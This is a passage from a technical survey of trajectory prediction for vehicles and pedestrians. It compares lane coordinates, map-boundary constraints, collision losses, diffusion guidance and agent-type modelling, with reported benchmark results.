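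On bent roads, the same penalty reduced Wayformer's off-road measure from 4.16 to 1.69 for Argoverse 2, but only from 8.89 to 7.41 for nuScenes. Because such a penalty applies only during training, it can help a network keep its predictions on the roads it was trained on, but it can't guarantee that they will stay on a new road.

### Measuring along the lane

Hallgarten and colleagues changed the coordinates instead of the loss. Their wrapper, which fits around an existing predictor, describes each position by its distance s along a lane's centreline and its distance d to the side of it. These are called Frenet coordinates. To convert back to an ordinary position p:

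p = c(s) + d · n(s)

where c(s) is the point on the centreline at distance s and n(s) is a unit arrow at right angles to the lane there.

In the smooth turn described earlier, the lane is 8 m to the side at 25 m ahead of the car, so a forecast that extends the car's motion in a straight line ends far off the road. In lane coordinates, the same extrapolation increases s steadily and leaves d unchanged. Converting the result back gives a path that follows the bend, even though the network only extrapolates.

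The wrapper works as follows:

1. It picks the nearest lane that points within 45° of the car's heading, extends it to 110 m, and makes a separate centreline for each branch at a fork.
2. It converts the whole scene into the coordinates of each centreline, adding the lane's curvature so that the network can still tell a bend from a straight.
3. The predictor forecasts several paths for each centreline, and the wrapper converts them back.
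4. A small network estimates how likely the driver is to take each centreline. The wrapper then keeps the six most probable paths, skipping any that end within 1 m of one already chosen.

The table gives the off-road probability on double turns.

| Forecasting method | Ordinary coordinates | Lane coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 63.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiPath++ | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| A few fixed accelerations, nothing learned | 57.6% | 1.1% |

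The bottom row suggests that it is mostly the lane coordinates that keep predictions on the road. Learning still matters for accuracy. On the same roads, the fixed accelerations in lane coordinates had a minADE of 2.18 m, against 0.99 m for LaneGCN.

The wrapper makes predictions slightly worse on ordinary roads. On the original Argoverse scenes, it raised LaneGCN's minADE from 0.65 m to 0.74 m and its off-road probability from 0.7% to 1.1%. Some errors occur when the car has just passed a fork, because the wrapper assigns the car to one branch and misses the other. The predictor sometimes recovers by forecasting a path well away from its reference lane. This is possible because d has no limit, so lane coordinates favour lane-following without enforcing it.

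### Tests since 2025

Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, do enforce it. From the map, their method works out every direction the car may legally take, up to six, and traces the left and right edges of each. The network can then choose only how to blend the edges:

pⱼ = wⱼ·Lⱼ + (1 − wⱼ)·Rⱼ, with 0 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1

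Lⱼ and Rⱼ are matching points on the left and right edges, so the blended point always lies between them. The network also outputs accelerations within ±8 m/s², and a steering model turns the result into a path with no curves too tight for a car.

On bent versions of 100 Argoverse 2 scenes, the unmodified predictor, HPTR, left the road in 66% of cases. With the boundaries, it left the road in 1%, because of small errors in smoothing the edges. On the ordinary validation data, adding the boundaries raised minADE from 0.88 m to 0.95 m and the miss rate from 26% to 30%.

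The constraint also helped with left U-turns, which appeared in the validation data but not in training. Adding the boundaries reduced HPTR's minFDE on them from 20.2 m to 3.8 m, because the method had listed the U-turn as a legal option. Even with the boundaries, every left U-turn forecast missed by more than 2 m.

Bent roads are still artificial. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, used real ones, training in Boston and testing in Singapore, where people drive on the left, and then the reverse. Their approach first teaches a network which of 415 standard paths obey rules such as staying on the road and stopping at red lights. It then trains the network on recorded driving, with a penalty for moving its weights θ away from the values θ₀ that it learned from the rules:

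penalty = (λ/2) · (θ − θ₀)ᵀ P (θ − θ₀)

P is larger for weights that the rules pinned down firmly. Enough contrary evidence from real driving can still move them.

Adding rules reduced the six-second error of the most probable path from 10.95 m to 10.57 m for the Boston-trained network in Singapore, and from 12.18 m to 11.76 m for the Singapore-trained network in Boston. Also modelling the randomness of drivers' behaviour brought the errors down to 10.09 m and 11.21 m respectively. These gains are modest, and the rule about staying on the road seems to have contributed little to them. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, that rule alone gave an error of 9.63 m, against 9.57 m with no rules and 9.28 m with only the rules about stopping. Manas and colleagues did not measure off-road rates, so their test cannot show whether a rate like the 66% on bent roads also occurs in a real foreign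 city.

### Hard or soft constraints

A hard constraint gives every path outside the permitted area a probability of zero. A soft one makes such paths less likely but keeps them possible, for example by scaling their probabilities:

p_soft(path) ∝ p(path) · exp(−λ · c(path))

The cost c is zero for a path that follows the map and grows as the path departs from it. If λc = 3, the path keeps about 5% of its original weight before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. As λ grows without limit, the soft constraint becomes a hard one.

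The best argument for hard constraints is that they work on roads unlike those in the training data. Abouelazm and colleagues cut the off-road rate from 66% to 1%, while training penalties left many errors. False paths also do harm because each takes one of six candidate slots that a realistic path could have filled.

But the bent-road test favours predictors that always keep vehicles on the road. Its "true" path is the recorded one, bent along with the road, so a driver who stayed on the road in the recording also stays on it in the test, and a predictor that never predicts a vehicle mounting a kerb is not penalised.

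One argument for soft constraints, which make off-road paths unlikely rather than impossible, is that real drivers do mount kerbs. Suppose a lorry blocks a lane and one driver in 1,000 would go round it over the pavement. The car behind slows and angles towards the kerb, which drivers about to mount the kerb do 200 times as often as other drivers. The probability that the car will mount the kerb is now 0.2/(0.2 + 0.999), or about 17%. If the predictor had started with a probability of zero, no movement of the car could have raised it. In the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a rule about where pedestrians cross excluded what was actually happening.

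*Online Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Policy Anticipation Network and Optimization-based Context Reasoning* (2019) applied this reasoning even to physical limits. It penalizes paths that curve more tightly than the car can steer, in proportion to the square of the excess, but doesn't rule them out, because cars sometimes skid. Hard physical limits can also exclude recorded paths. Under Abouelazm and colleagues' limits, 29% of the recorded paths in Argoverse 2 are impossible, partly because of noise in the data, and even the best possible forecast within those limits would have an average error of 0.21 m.

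A hard constraint also depends on an accurate and complete map. It would have forced forecasts to follow the faulty annotations behind most of Argoverse's off-road cases, and it cannot be applied where the map is missing. Abouelazm and colleagues' method could not construct boundaries in 0.28% of Argoverse 2 scenarios, about 700 of them, because of gaps and inconsistencies in the map.

Work from 2026 suggests that fitting predicted paths more closely to the map narrows the range of futures. Han and colleagues' predictor scores 64 standard manoeuvres by how close each ends to a lane the car can reach, and keeps the best 16. In a variant that also reshaped the manoeuvres to fit the map, the share of paths on the road rose from 94% to 98%, but the average distance between the candidates' end points shrank from 16.2 m to 10.4 m. The paths clustered around ordinary lane-following, and Han and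 colleagues left the variant out of their final system. *MoCAR* (2026) reports that most of its predictor's errors occur when it picks the path that fits the map best and the driver acts later or does something less common.

Soft constraints have a weakness too, because the planner may never receive a path that has a low probability. If a predictor returns six paths, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will rarely be among them. It seems better to use lane coordinates or boundaries from the map to shape most of the candidate paths, and to reserve at least one for a driver who ignores the map. It is hard to say how much probability to give that candidate, since none of these studies measures how often drivers mount kerbs or go the wrong way.

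The ego vehicle's path is different because the system chooses it. *SV-WAM* (2026) penalises plans in which any part of the ego vehicle comes too close to the edge of the drivable area. A strict rule makes sense for a vehicle that can obey it, but other drivers may leave the drivable area.

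## How are predicted paths kept clear of obstacles, and how well does it work?

Pedestrians and warehouse vehicles often cross open ground without lanes, where the firmest limits on their movement are walls, pillars and shelves. A predictor can keep paths clear of these obstacles by simulating a force that pushes away from them, by taking a map of them as input, by penalising collisions during training, or by correcting its forecasts as it generates them. Giving a neural network the map does surprisingly little on its own to prevent collisions, while methods that penalise collisions reduce them much more.

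Researchers have tested these methods with accurate maps of fixed obstacles, which a live perception system may not have. They counted predicted paths that cross an obstacle, not crashes.

### A push away from the wall

In 1995, Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed treating a pedestrian as if forces were acting on them. The forces represent motives, not physical contact. One pulls the person towards their next waypoint at their preferred speed, others push them away from people and walls, and attractions such as shop windows can draw them aside. The sum gives the person's acceleration:

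F = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ pushes from people + Σ pushes from walls + Σ attractions

Here v is the current velocity, v₀ the preferred speed and e the direction of the next waypoint. The constant τ, set to 0.5 s, determines how quickly the person returns to that speed and direction. The push from a wall depends on the distance d to its nearest point:

F_wall = −∇U(d), with U(d) = U₀ · exp(−d/R)

This force points straight away from the wall and has strength (U₀/R) · exp(−d/R). Helbing and Molnár used U₀ = 10 m²/s² and R = 0.2 m. With these values, the force is 0.3 m/s² at 1 m, 4.1 m/s² at 0.5 m and 18 m/s² at 0.2 m.

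If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s towards a wall 2 m ahead and the next waypoint lies directly behind it, the simulated person stops 58 cm from the wall and stays there. At that distance, the wall's push balances the pull towards the waypoint, which is 1.4/0.5 = 2.8 m/s² for someone standing still. The push prevents a collision but does not steer the person around the wall. The model relies on its waypoints for that, because they follow the shortest route to the destination and so already lead past the wall.

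### Obstacles as an input

A robot rarely knows where the people around it are going. Pfeiffer, Paolo and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-driven Model for Interaction-aware Pedestrian Motion Prediction in Object Cluttered Environments*, point out that the social force model cannot predict their paths without knowing this. Their predictor learns from recorded walks instead. Its map is an occupancy grid that marks each cell around the pedestrian as free or blocked and rotates with the pedestrian's heading.

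A convolutional network compresses this grid into 64 numbers. Pfeiffer and colleagues first trained it to rebuild the grid from those numbers, so that the numbers would retain the layout. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next, combines these numbers with the person's velocity and the distance to the nearest other pedestrian in each direction, and outputs the person's velocities over the whole forecast period. The obstacle grid made forecasts significantly more accurate, especially in cluttered places. A robot could build such a grid with a range finder, but Pfeiffer and colleagues assumed it was already available.

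Obstacles can also be given to the predictor as outlines. *Lanes Are Not Enough* (Prutsch, Wess and Possegger, 2025) does this to predict the paths of forklifts, reach trucks and order pickers in warehouses. Lanes are a weak guide there because drivers take shortcuts, and a predictor given only the lanes cannot learn which corners are safe to cut. The paper's module, ECTX ("environment context"), takes the shapes of racks, walls, machines, storage areas, charging stations, gates and open floor from the building's floor plan. A small network converts each shape, represented by up to 160 points, into an embedding. The predictor's attention layers then process these embeddings together with those of the lanes and vehicles.

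The experiment used simulated traffic from two warehouses, one for training and one for testing. The predictor, a reduced version of the Forecast-MAE model, took five seconds of motion as input and predicted four candidate paths for the next six seconds.

| Scene context | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.671 m | 1.489 m |
| Obstacles and areas | 0.637 m | 1.380 m |
| Lanes | 0.487 m | 1.033 m |
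| Both | 0.473 m | 0.982 m |

Lanes accounted for most of the improvement, and adding the other shapes reduced the final error by a further 5%. The final error of the most probable candidate rose slightly, from 2.67 m to 2.70 m, so the extra context seems to help mainly with the other candidates. On Argoverse 2, where lanes already guide most cars, adding ECTX to another predictor reduced minADE only from 0.730 m to 0.724 m.

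In pictures from the warehouse test, forecasts made without ECTX turn through a rack or clip a corner, while forecasts made with it follow the aisles. However, Prutsch and colleagues do not report a collision rate, and displacement errors are a poor substitute for one. The effect on collisions could be much larger than 5%, or smaller.

### Drawing positions on the scene

When a picture of the scene is compressed into a list of numbers, the list may record that there is a pillar, but it no longer shows which part of a path lines up with it. Mangalam, An and colleagues (2020), in *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting*, argue that this is why earlier predictors made poor use of images. They note that the most accurate predictor on one benchmark at the time used no image.

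Their predictor, Y-Net, keeps the path and the scene in the same picture:

1. A segmentation network labels each pixel of an overhead image by what it shows, such as pavement, road, tree or structure.
2. Y-Net draws every past position as a heat map of the same size and stacks these maps on top of the labels.
3. A convolutional network produces one heat map of where the person may be at the end of the forecast, and others for waypoints along the way.
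4. To choose end points, Y-Net draws 10,000 samples from the first map, discards those from pixels with less than 1% of the peak probability, and groups the rest into clusters.
5. For each end point, it multiplies the waypoint map by a bell-shaped map centred on the straight line to that end point. Waypoints on other routes drop out.
6. A second decoder draws a heat map for each time step of the path.

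A pixel on a wall can now receive a probability close to zero, so the scene directly affects the forecast position. The path can still cross an obstacle, because Y-Net has to turn each probability map back into a point. When it needs a single waypoint, it averages all the positions on the map, weighted by their probabilities. If a person is equally likely to pass a pillar on the left or the right, that average lies inside the pillar.

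On ETH/UCY, with 20 candidates, Y-Net had a minADE of 0.18 m and a minFDE of 0.27 m. The best earlier predictor had 0.19 m and 0.41 m, so most of the gain was at the end point. Mangalam and colleagues also extended forecasts to a minute. They did not count collisions, so it is unknown how often the predicted paths crossed obstacles.

### Steering the samples

A diffusion model offers another place to intervene, because it refines a path over many steps and a program can correct the path at each one. Rempe, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Trace and Pace*, built such a model, TRACE, to animate crowds of pedestrians. At each of TRACE's 100 steps, the network estimates the finished path, x̂, and the guidance then shifts that estimate:

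x̃ = x̂ − α · Σ · ∇J(x̂)

J measures how badly the path violates a goal, such as staying out of obstacles. Its gradient ∇J gives the direction of change to the noisy path that would increase the violation, so moving the path the opposite way reduces it. Σ is the noise variance at that step, and α sets the strength of the correction. The network doesn't need to be retrained for a new goal.

For obstacles, TRACE lays a grid of 10 × 10 points over the person's outline at each moment of the path. Every point inside an obstacle adds to the loss:

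J_point = 1 − d/b

where d is the distance to the nearest point of the outline that is still free, and b is the outline's diagonal. The calculation treats the points inside as fixed to the obstacle, so the loss falls only if the free part of the body moves away from them. That pushes the person back out. If the whole outline is inside, no free point remains and the formula gives no direction, which is the same weakness that the ellipse loss has for cars far off the road.

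Rempe and colleagues tested TRACE on simulated crowds in a 15 × 15 m space with up to 20 obstacles. The simulated pedestrians in the training data never collided with anything.

| Method | Obstacle collisions | Collisions between people |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Choosing the sample that best avoids obstacles | 1.8% | 12.3% |
| Steering away from obstacles, then choosing | 1.4% | 12.4% |
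| Steering people away from each other, then choosing | 5.8% | 0.0% |

TRACE receives a map of the obstacles in all four cases, so 5% of paths still collided even with a map and faultless training data. Most of the improvement came from generating several paths and discarding the bad ones, while steering added only 0.4 percentage points. Any predictor that generates several candidate paths could use the same filter. The filter selects paths by clearance, so a planner would still need to know how probable each remaining path is.

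The last row shows that steering people away from each other eliminated collisions between them but did not reduce collisions with obstacles, which rose slightly.

TRACE is also slow, taking one to three seconds per person. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4 to 4.2 m. This delay matters little for animation but is too long for a vehicle.

### Making collisions costly in training

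ECAM, published by Rosin and colleagues in June 2025, is an add-on for existing predictors. It adds a contrastive term and a collision term to the training loss, so the trained predictor needs no extra step to avoid obstacles.

The contrastive loss trains the network to distinguish the place a person really went from places near obstacles. For a chosen future moment, the person's true position is the positive example. ECAM then picks ten points on the outlines of obstacles and places eight points around each, 50 cm away, which gives 80 negative examples. One small network turns each example into a key k. Another turns the predictor's internal summary of the map and the person's past into a query q. The loss is:

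L_contrast = −log [ exp(2q·k₀) / Σⱼ exp(2q·kⱼ) ]

where k₀ is the key of the true position and the sum covers all 81 examples. If the query matches every key equally well, the loss is log 81, or 4.4. If q·k₀ rises to 2 while the other products stay at zero, the loss drops to 0.9. To achieve this, the predictor's summary has to contain information about where the obstacles are.

Some of the negative examples lie on walkable ground beside the obstacle. People do walk within half a metre of walls, as the pedestrian in the example might after turning, so this loss can discourage the model from predicting positions close to correct ones.

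The collision loss acts on the forecasts themselves:

L_collision = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/|Cᵢ|) · Σ_{k in Cᵢ} ‖Ŷᵢₖ − Yᵢ‖²

N is the number of people, Cᵢ is the set of person i's candidates that have a point on an obstacle, Ŷᵢₖ is one of those candidates, and Yᵢ is the path person i took. Someone with no colliding candidates adds nothing to the loss.

In the earlier example of six candidates at the wall, one turns along it correctly and five go straight through. Ordinary training corrects only the first. The collision loss corrects the other five, but it pulls them towards the recorded path rather than the nearest free ground, so the candidates become more alike. Rosin and colleagues suggest this is one reason ECAM reduces accuracy somewhat. Where half the people turn left and half turn right, the corrections to a candidate that goes straight on also partly cancel out.

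Rosin and colleagues added ECAM to three predictors of different designs. They trained each predictor on four of the five ETH/UCY scenes and tested it on the fifth, holding out each scene in turn. The table gives averages over all scenes and five runs.

| Predictor | Collision rate before | With ECAM | Reduction | minADE / minFDE before | With ECAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrajectory-SGCN (graph network) | 14.1% | 8.0% | 43% | 0.22 / 0.39 m | 0.22 / 0.37 m |
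| EigenTrajectory-AgentFormer (attention) | 12.1% | 6.7% | 45% | 0.23 / 0.39 m | 0.24 / 0.41 m |
| SingularTrajectory (diffusion) | 8.4% | 3.9% | 53% | 0.22 / 0.34 m | 0.24 / 0.38 m |

Average error rose by at most 2 cm and end-point error by at most 4 cm, and the graph network's end points became slightly more accurate. This is a good trade for a robot that has to avoid people. However, about one in 25 paths from the best version still ran into something, and the rate ranged from 0.7% in one scene to 7.2% in another.

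Part of the improvement may come from how the study counts collisions. ECAM uses the same collision check in training and evaluation, and this check misses a candidate path that crosses a thin wall between two forecast points. Such a path is not penalized in training or counted as a collision in the results.

### Why the map alone did so little

To find out which part of ECAM mattered, Rosin and colleagues added its components to SingularTrajectory separately, in another set of runs.

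| Version | Collision rate | minADE / minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.36% | 0.21 / 0.32 m |
| Map added to the refinement stage | 8.19% | 0.22 / 0.36 m |
| Contrastive loss without collision loss | 7.38% | 0.23 / 0.36 m |
| Collision loss without contrastive loss | 5.46% | 0.24 / 0.38 m |
| Full ECAM | 4.09% | 0.24 / 0.38 m |

The original predictor used the map to generate its first rough candidates, but not to refine them. Using the map during refinement as well lowered the collision rate by only 2%.

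This happens because ordinary training corrects only the best candidate path, which is much the same cause Rahimi and Alahi gave for cars that leave the road. Real people do not walk through walls, so the best candidate is usually well clear of them, and training barely penalizes a network for ignoring the map.

This also explains why the contrastive loss achieved little by itself. The network learned to represent obstacles, but nothing in its training connected that representation to the colliding candidates until the collision loss was added. With both terms, the collision rate fell from 5.46% to 4.09% with no further drop in accuracy, so the better representation does help when combined with the collision loss.

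### Finding a way round

*Scenario Compliant Indoor Pedestrian Trajectory Reconstruction from Partial Observation* (Dang, Quintero and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similarly small effect in a task that should be easier than forecasting. The model is given two places where sensors detected a person, for example at either end of a stretch without cameras, and the time between the detections, and it fills in the path. It is a diffusion model that imitates recorded paths, with no penalty for collisions. Its input includes a map of the building with the start and end marked as bright spots. It generates 100 paths for each case, and Dang and colleagues score the median position at each time step.

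With the scene input, the model's reconstructed paths hit obstacles less often than without it. In simulated buildings, with paths from a crowd simulator based on the social force model, the share that hit an obstacle fell from 17.4% to 14.1%, a relative reduction of 19%. On real data from location tags on baskets and trolleys in four German supermarkets, it fell from 27.2% to 25.8%, a relative reduction of 5%. The scene input changed whether a shopper's path collided in only about one case in 20, and in a third of those cases it caused a collision rather than preventing one.

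Results in simulation and reality differ most clearly when an obstacle stands between the two points. Dang and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the shortest free route was more than 10% longer than a straight line. These made up 11% to 15% of the tests but about half of the collisions. With the scene input, the collision rate in these cases fell from 79% to 61% in simulation but only from 93% to 92% for real shoppers, where the model had hardly learned to go around obstacles. Using the median path does not explain the shopper result, since 89% of the individual predicted paths also collided.

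One likely reason is that shoppers pass the same shelf in many different ways, while the simulated pedestrians nearly always take the shortest route. Another is that the network reduces the map of the whole building to a 7 × 7 grid of features and then to 256 numbers. The largest supermarket map measures 210 × 148 m, so each cell covers 30 × 21 m, enough for several aisles. This is the loss of alignment that Mangalam and colleagues described six years earlier.

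Two further tests on the simulated buildings support the same conclusion. When Dang and colleagues halved the resolution of the map, the collision rate rose to 18.8%, no better than without a map. When they kept the resolution but removed the bright spots, the rate was 18.4%. Without the spots, everyone in a building gets the same summary of the map, so it cannot show which obstacles matter to a particular person.

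Dang and colleagues' 5% is consistent with the halving that ECAM achieved, because the 5% is the effect of scene input alone, and the comparable step in the ECAM study yielded 2%. It is still unknown whether ECAM teaches a predictor to go round obstacles, because Rosin and colleagues did not report blocked routes separately. Their method may mostly have removed paths that clipped a corner.

A simple route planner that searched the map for the shortest free path did far better at avoiding obstacles, hitting something in only 0.1% of cases. Its average error on the shoppers was within about 1% of the diffusion model's. But it gives a single path at constant speed, while real shoppers take detours and stop. On a score that compares the whole range of generated paths with what happened, its error was 31% higher.

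Dang and colleagues conclude that generative models need guidance or planning to enforce obstacle avoidance. That seems right, and the same idea could work in forecasting. A forecasting model isn't given the end point, but it could sample several, as Y-Net does, and plan a route to each.

Even the 5% figure comes from a test under favourable conditions. Dang and colleagues drew the supermarket maps by hand from floor plans. Where tracked points fell inside shelves or walls, they moved the points out or cut the track there. They also tested the model in the same stores it was trained on. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have none of these advantages.

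### Keeping agents out of each other's way

Other people and vehicles are moving obstacles, and a map cannot show where they will be. The predictor has to forecast paths for them that do not collide with each other. Ordinary training does not enforce this, because it picks the best candidate path for each agent separately.

Suppose two people meet head-on in a corridor and each steps to their own right. A predictor gives two candidate futures. In the first, the first person steps right and the second steps left, and in the other they do the reverse. The two people collide in both futures, but each person's minADE is zero because their real path appears in one of them.

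Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, address this by changing the order of two operations. Let eₙₖ be the error for agent n in candidate future k:

separate loss = Σₙ minₖ eₙₖ

joint loss = minₖ Σₙ eₙₖ

The separate loss picks the best candidate for each agent and then sums the errors, whereas the joint loss sums all agents' errors within each future and then picks the future with the lowest total. If each wrong step in the corridor puts a person 1 m from their true path, the separate loss is zero and the joint loss is 1 m. The same change turns minADE into a joint measure. Weng and colleagues found that joint errors were often twice the separate ones for existing predictors with 20 candidates.

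They added the joint loss to the training of AgentFormer, a pedestrian predictor that uses attention. On ETH/UCY, joint errors were 7% lower than those of the previous best method, and the share of people whose forecast path collided with somebody else's, averaged over all candidate futures, was 16% lower. Collisions became rarer even though the loss has no term for them, because it rewards the predictor for matching recorded futures as a whole, and those contain few collisions.

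The count includes a collision between two people only if their centres come within 20 cm of each other, which is lenient because a body is wider than that. However, it is stricter than ECAM's check in covering the lines between forecast points as well as the points themselves.

*A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to road traffic in Argoverse 2. The method adds up the end-point errors of all agents in each of six candidate futures and trains only the future with the smallest total. In the predicted future closest to what happened, the share of scenes with a collision between agents fell from 0.02 to 0.01. Because these figures are coarsely rounded, the true reduction could be well above or below half.

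Joint training also makes each agent's predicted path less accurate, with an average end-point error of 1.52 m, compared with 0.89 m when the best candidate is picked for each agent separately. However, those best candidates can be identified only after the agents' true paths are known. To consider every combination of six candidates for each of eight agents, a planner would have to evaluate 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible futures.

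These methods make overlaps rarer but do not rule them out. TRACE can steer a simulated crowd until no overlaps remain, which suits animation. If a vehicle used the same guidance to forecast traffic, the guidance would also remove forecasts of real collisions, such as a car about to hit a cyclist.

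## How does the type of agent change the forecast?

An agent's type affects how sharply it can turn, how far it is likely to go, how other agents respond to it and what map features mean for it, such as whether a pavement is a path or a boundary. Designers can build these differences into a predictor's equations of motion, network weights, candidate end points, links between agents or use of the map.

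End points differ between pedestrians and vehicles mainly because their speeds differ. In eight seconds, a pedestrian at 1.4 m/s covers 11 m and a car at 15 m/s covers 120 m, so a set of end points that suits one won't work for the other.

A network can learn some of the effect of agent type without type labels. In *Scene Compliant Trajectory Forecast with Agent-Centric Spatio-Temporal Grids*, Ridel, Deo and colleagues (2019) gave a single network an overhead image of the ground and the past positions of pedestrians, cyclists and other agents filmed from a drone. The network was not given the agents' types, but its forecasts still favoured crossings for pedestrians and streets for cyclists, presumably because an agent's speed indicates its type. A label should help most when an agent has barely moved, because its speed then reveals little about its type.

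### Equations of motion

The usual equations for a car-like agent are those of the unicycle model, here in the version that includes acceleration:

ẋ = v cos φ, ẏ = v sin φ, φ̇ = ω, v̇ = a

The agent has position (x, y), heading φ and speed v. The network predicts the turn rate ω and the acceleration a, and the program integrates them step by step to get positions. Velocity always points along the heading, so the agent cannot slide sideways.

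For a freely moving agent, the single integrator is enough:

ẋ = uₓ, ẏ = u_y

Here the network forecasts the velocity u itself, which can point anywhere and change direction at once.

A car and a pedestrian that both move at a steady 1.4 m/s for two seconds each cover 2.8 m. If the car's minimum turning radius is 5 m, its sharpest turn takes it through 32° and leaves it 2.7 m ahead and 0.8 m to the side of its starting point. The pedestrian can end 2.8 m to the side or 2.8 m behind. The unicycle equations alone would let the car spin almost on the spot, so the turning radius is added as a limit on the turn rate, |ω| ≤ v/5.

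At 8 m/s, the single integrator allows a forecast that puts a car 16 m directly to the left of its starting point after two seconds. A real car following the arc of 12 m radius from the junction example would be 11.7 m ahead and 9.2 m to the left, and even that turn would use more than three quarters of the tyre grip assumed in the bent-road tests.

### Trajectron++

Trajectron++, a predictor from 2020, combined agent types, maps and motion equations in one system, and later studies often used it as a baseline. It works as follows:

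1. It treats agents as nodes in a graph and links those close enough to affect each other. The types of the two agents determine the kind of link, so a pedestrian's effect on a car has different weights from a pedestrian's effect on another pedestrian.
2. Recurrent networks encode each agent's past and the combined influence of its neighbours. Agents of the same type share these networks, and each type has its own.
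3. A convolutional network encodes the map around the agent.
4. A decoder considers several kinds of behaviour that it has learned to distinguish, and for each one forecasts a distribution over the controls.
5. The equations for the agent's type convert the controls into positions: the unicycle model for vehicles and the single integrator for pedestrians.

The links have a direction because influence need not be mutual. For example, a driver may slow for a pedestrian who has not noticed the car. Distinguishing more types quickly reduces the data available for each ordered pair, since three types give nine pairs and eleven give 121.

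The table shows what happened to vehicle forecasts on nuScenes as the researchers added components. The errors are those of the most likely path.

| Version | Error after 1 s | Error after 4 s | Road boundary violations at 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion and other agents | 0.18 m | 2.24 m | 6.9% |
| With motion equations | 0.07 m | 2.17 m | 8.1% |
| With motion equations and map | 0.07 m | 2.20 m | 7.6% |

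A constant-velocity forecast was 2.73 m off after four seconds. Adding motion equations helped mostly in the first second and slightly increased the share of forecasts that left the road. Adding the map reversed part of that increase but did not improve accuracy. Giving the predictor the ego vehicle's planned path helped more, cutting the four-second error for other vehicles from 2.09 m to 1.50 m. For pedestrians, the equations and the map left the four-second error almost unchanged, at 0.62 m with them and 0.60 m without them.

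It would be a mistake to credit the whole improvement to the car-like equations. The basic version learned to match recorded velocities, while the versions with equations learned to match positions, which is what the test measures. On the ETH/UCY pedestrian scenes, where the single integrator adds no constraint, the same change still improved the negative log-likelihood from −0.74 to −1.14. (This score is lower when a forecast gives more probability to the true path.)

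The 2020 code also had a fault, which the developers later corrected. It computed an agent's acceleration at the last observed moment partly from the next two true positions, so the input contained information about the future. In nuScenes, which records two positions per second, those two positions cover the first second of the forecast. If the nuScenes runs had the same fault, their one-second errors are too low.

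Adding an obstacle map had a larger effect on Trajectron++ than the small effects seen in ECAM and in the supermarket study. On a university scene from ETH/UCY, it reduced the share of sampled paths that crossed an obstacle from 4.6% to 1.0%. Among pedestrians close to an obstacle, the share fell from 21.5% to 4.9%. This is probably because Trajectron++ is trained to give the true path a high probability, so it is penalized for any probability it places inside a wall, unlike in best-candidate training. But the result comes from one scene, where it may be unusually easy to keep paths clear of obstacles.

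### How current predictors use type

Recent leading models have dropped many of these components. *Mode-as-Sequence* feeds each agent's type, positions, velocity, heading and bounding-box size into one shared network. The network outputs positions directly, without motion equations, so it has to learn from examples that cars do not move sideways. It also needs no fixed set of end points for each type.

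Some complete driving systems still use separate predictors for different types of agent. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Apollo, an open-source driving platform that has one predictor for obstacles that aren't confined to lanes and others for vehicles following one or more lanes. Later versions added a pedestrian model that uses a semantic map. *BP-SGCN* (2025) instead replaces the given types with behaviour labels that it learns from motion, since two cyclists can behave as differently as a cyclist and a pedestrian.

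Labeling agents by type improves a forecast more when agents with the same label move alike. *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents* (Rodrigues de Almeida, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared predictors with and without labels. In a mock-up of an industrial workplace, the labels were roles, such as carrying a box or visiting in a group, and each role made up 14% to 26% of the data. Labels reduced the average error of an attention-based predictor from 0.72 m to 0.67 m. On drone footage of a campus, where 65% of agents were pedestrians and 1% were cars, the error fell only from 34.6 to 34.2 pixels, less than the variation between runs. A recurrent network did slightly worse with labels.

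### Accuracy by type

Waymo's benchmark covers vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Its *Motion Prediction* requires forecasts for up to eight agents per scene, chosen partly to balance the types. For pairs of agents, *Interaction Prediction* computes scores for each type separately and then averages them. A mixed pair is classed by its less common type, so a car and a cyclist count as a cyclist pair. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there was no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain active.

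The parallel version of *Mode-as-Sequence* won the 2025 interaction challenge with a joint minADE of 0.77 m, a joint minFDE of 1.69 m and a miss rate of 38%, averaged over agent types and over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds. Weighting the types equally keeps the average sensitive to errors for cyclists. A 0.9 m rise in the error for cyclists would raise the average by 0.3 m, but would raise a pooled score by less than 4 mm if cyclists made up 0.4% of it. Even with equal weighting, a predictor can offset poor forecasts for cyclists with good ones for vehicles.

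*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports errors for each agent type and compares shared with separate networks. The researchers used a large dataset from Lyft, recorded in Palo Alto, and a smaller one of their own from Tokyo. The table gives the error of the most likely path after three seconds.

| Agents | Share of data | Separate networks (Trajectron++) | Shared encoder, separate outputs | One shared network |
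|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto: cars | 24.5% | 1.74 m | 1.81 m | 1.71 m |
| Palo Alto: pedestrians | 3.3% | 0.62 m | 0.62 m | 0.63 m |
| Palo Alto: cyclists | 0.4% | 1.58 m | 1.26 m | 1.17 m |
| Tokyo: cars | 81.9% | 1.12 m | 1.31 m | 1.10 m |
| Tokyo: large vehicles | 12.4% | 1.54 m | 1.80 m | 1.53 m |
| Tokyo: pedestrians | 4.4% | 0.97 m | 1.29 m | 1.18 m |
| Tokyo: bicycles | 0.8% | 1.37 m | 1.42 m | 1.23 m |
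| Tokyo: motorcycles | 0.3% | 0.96 m | 1.05 m | 0.86 m |

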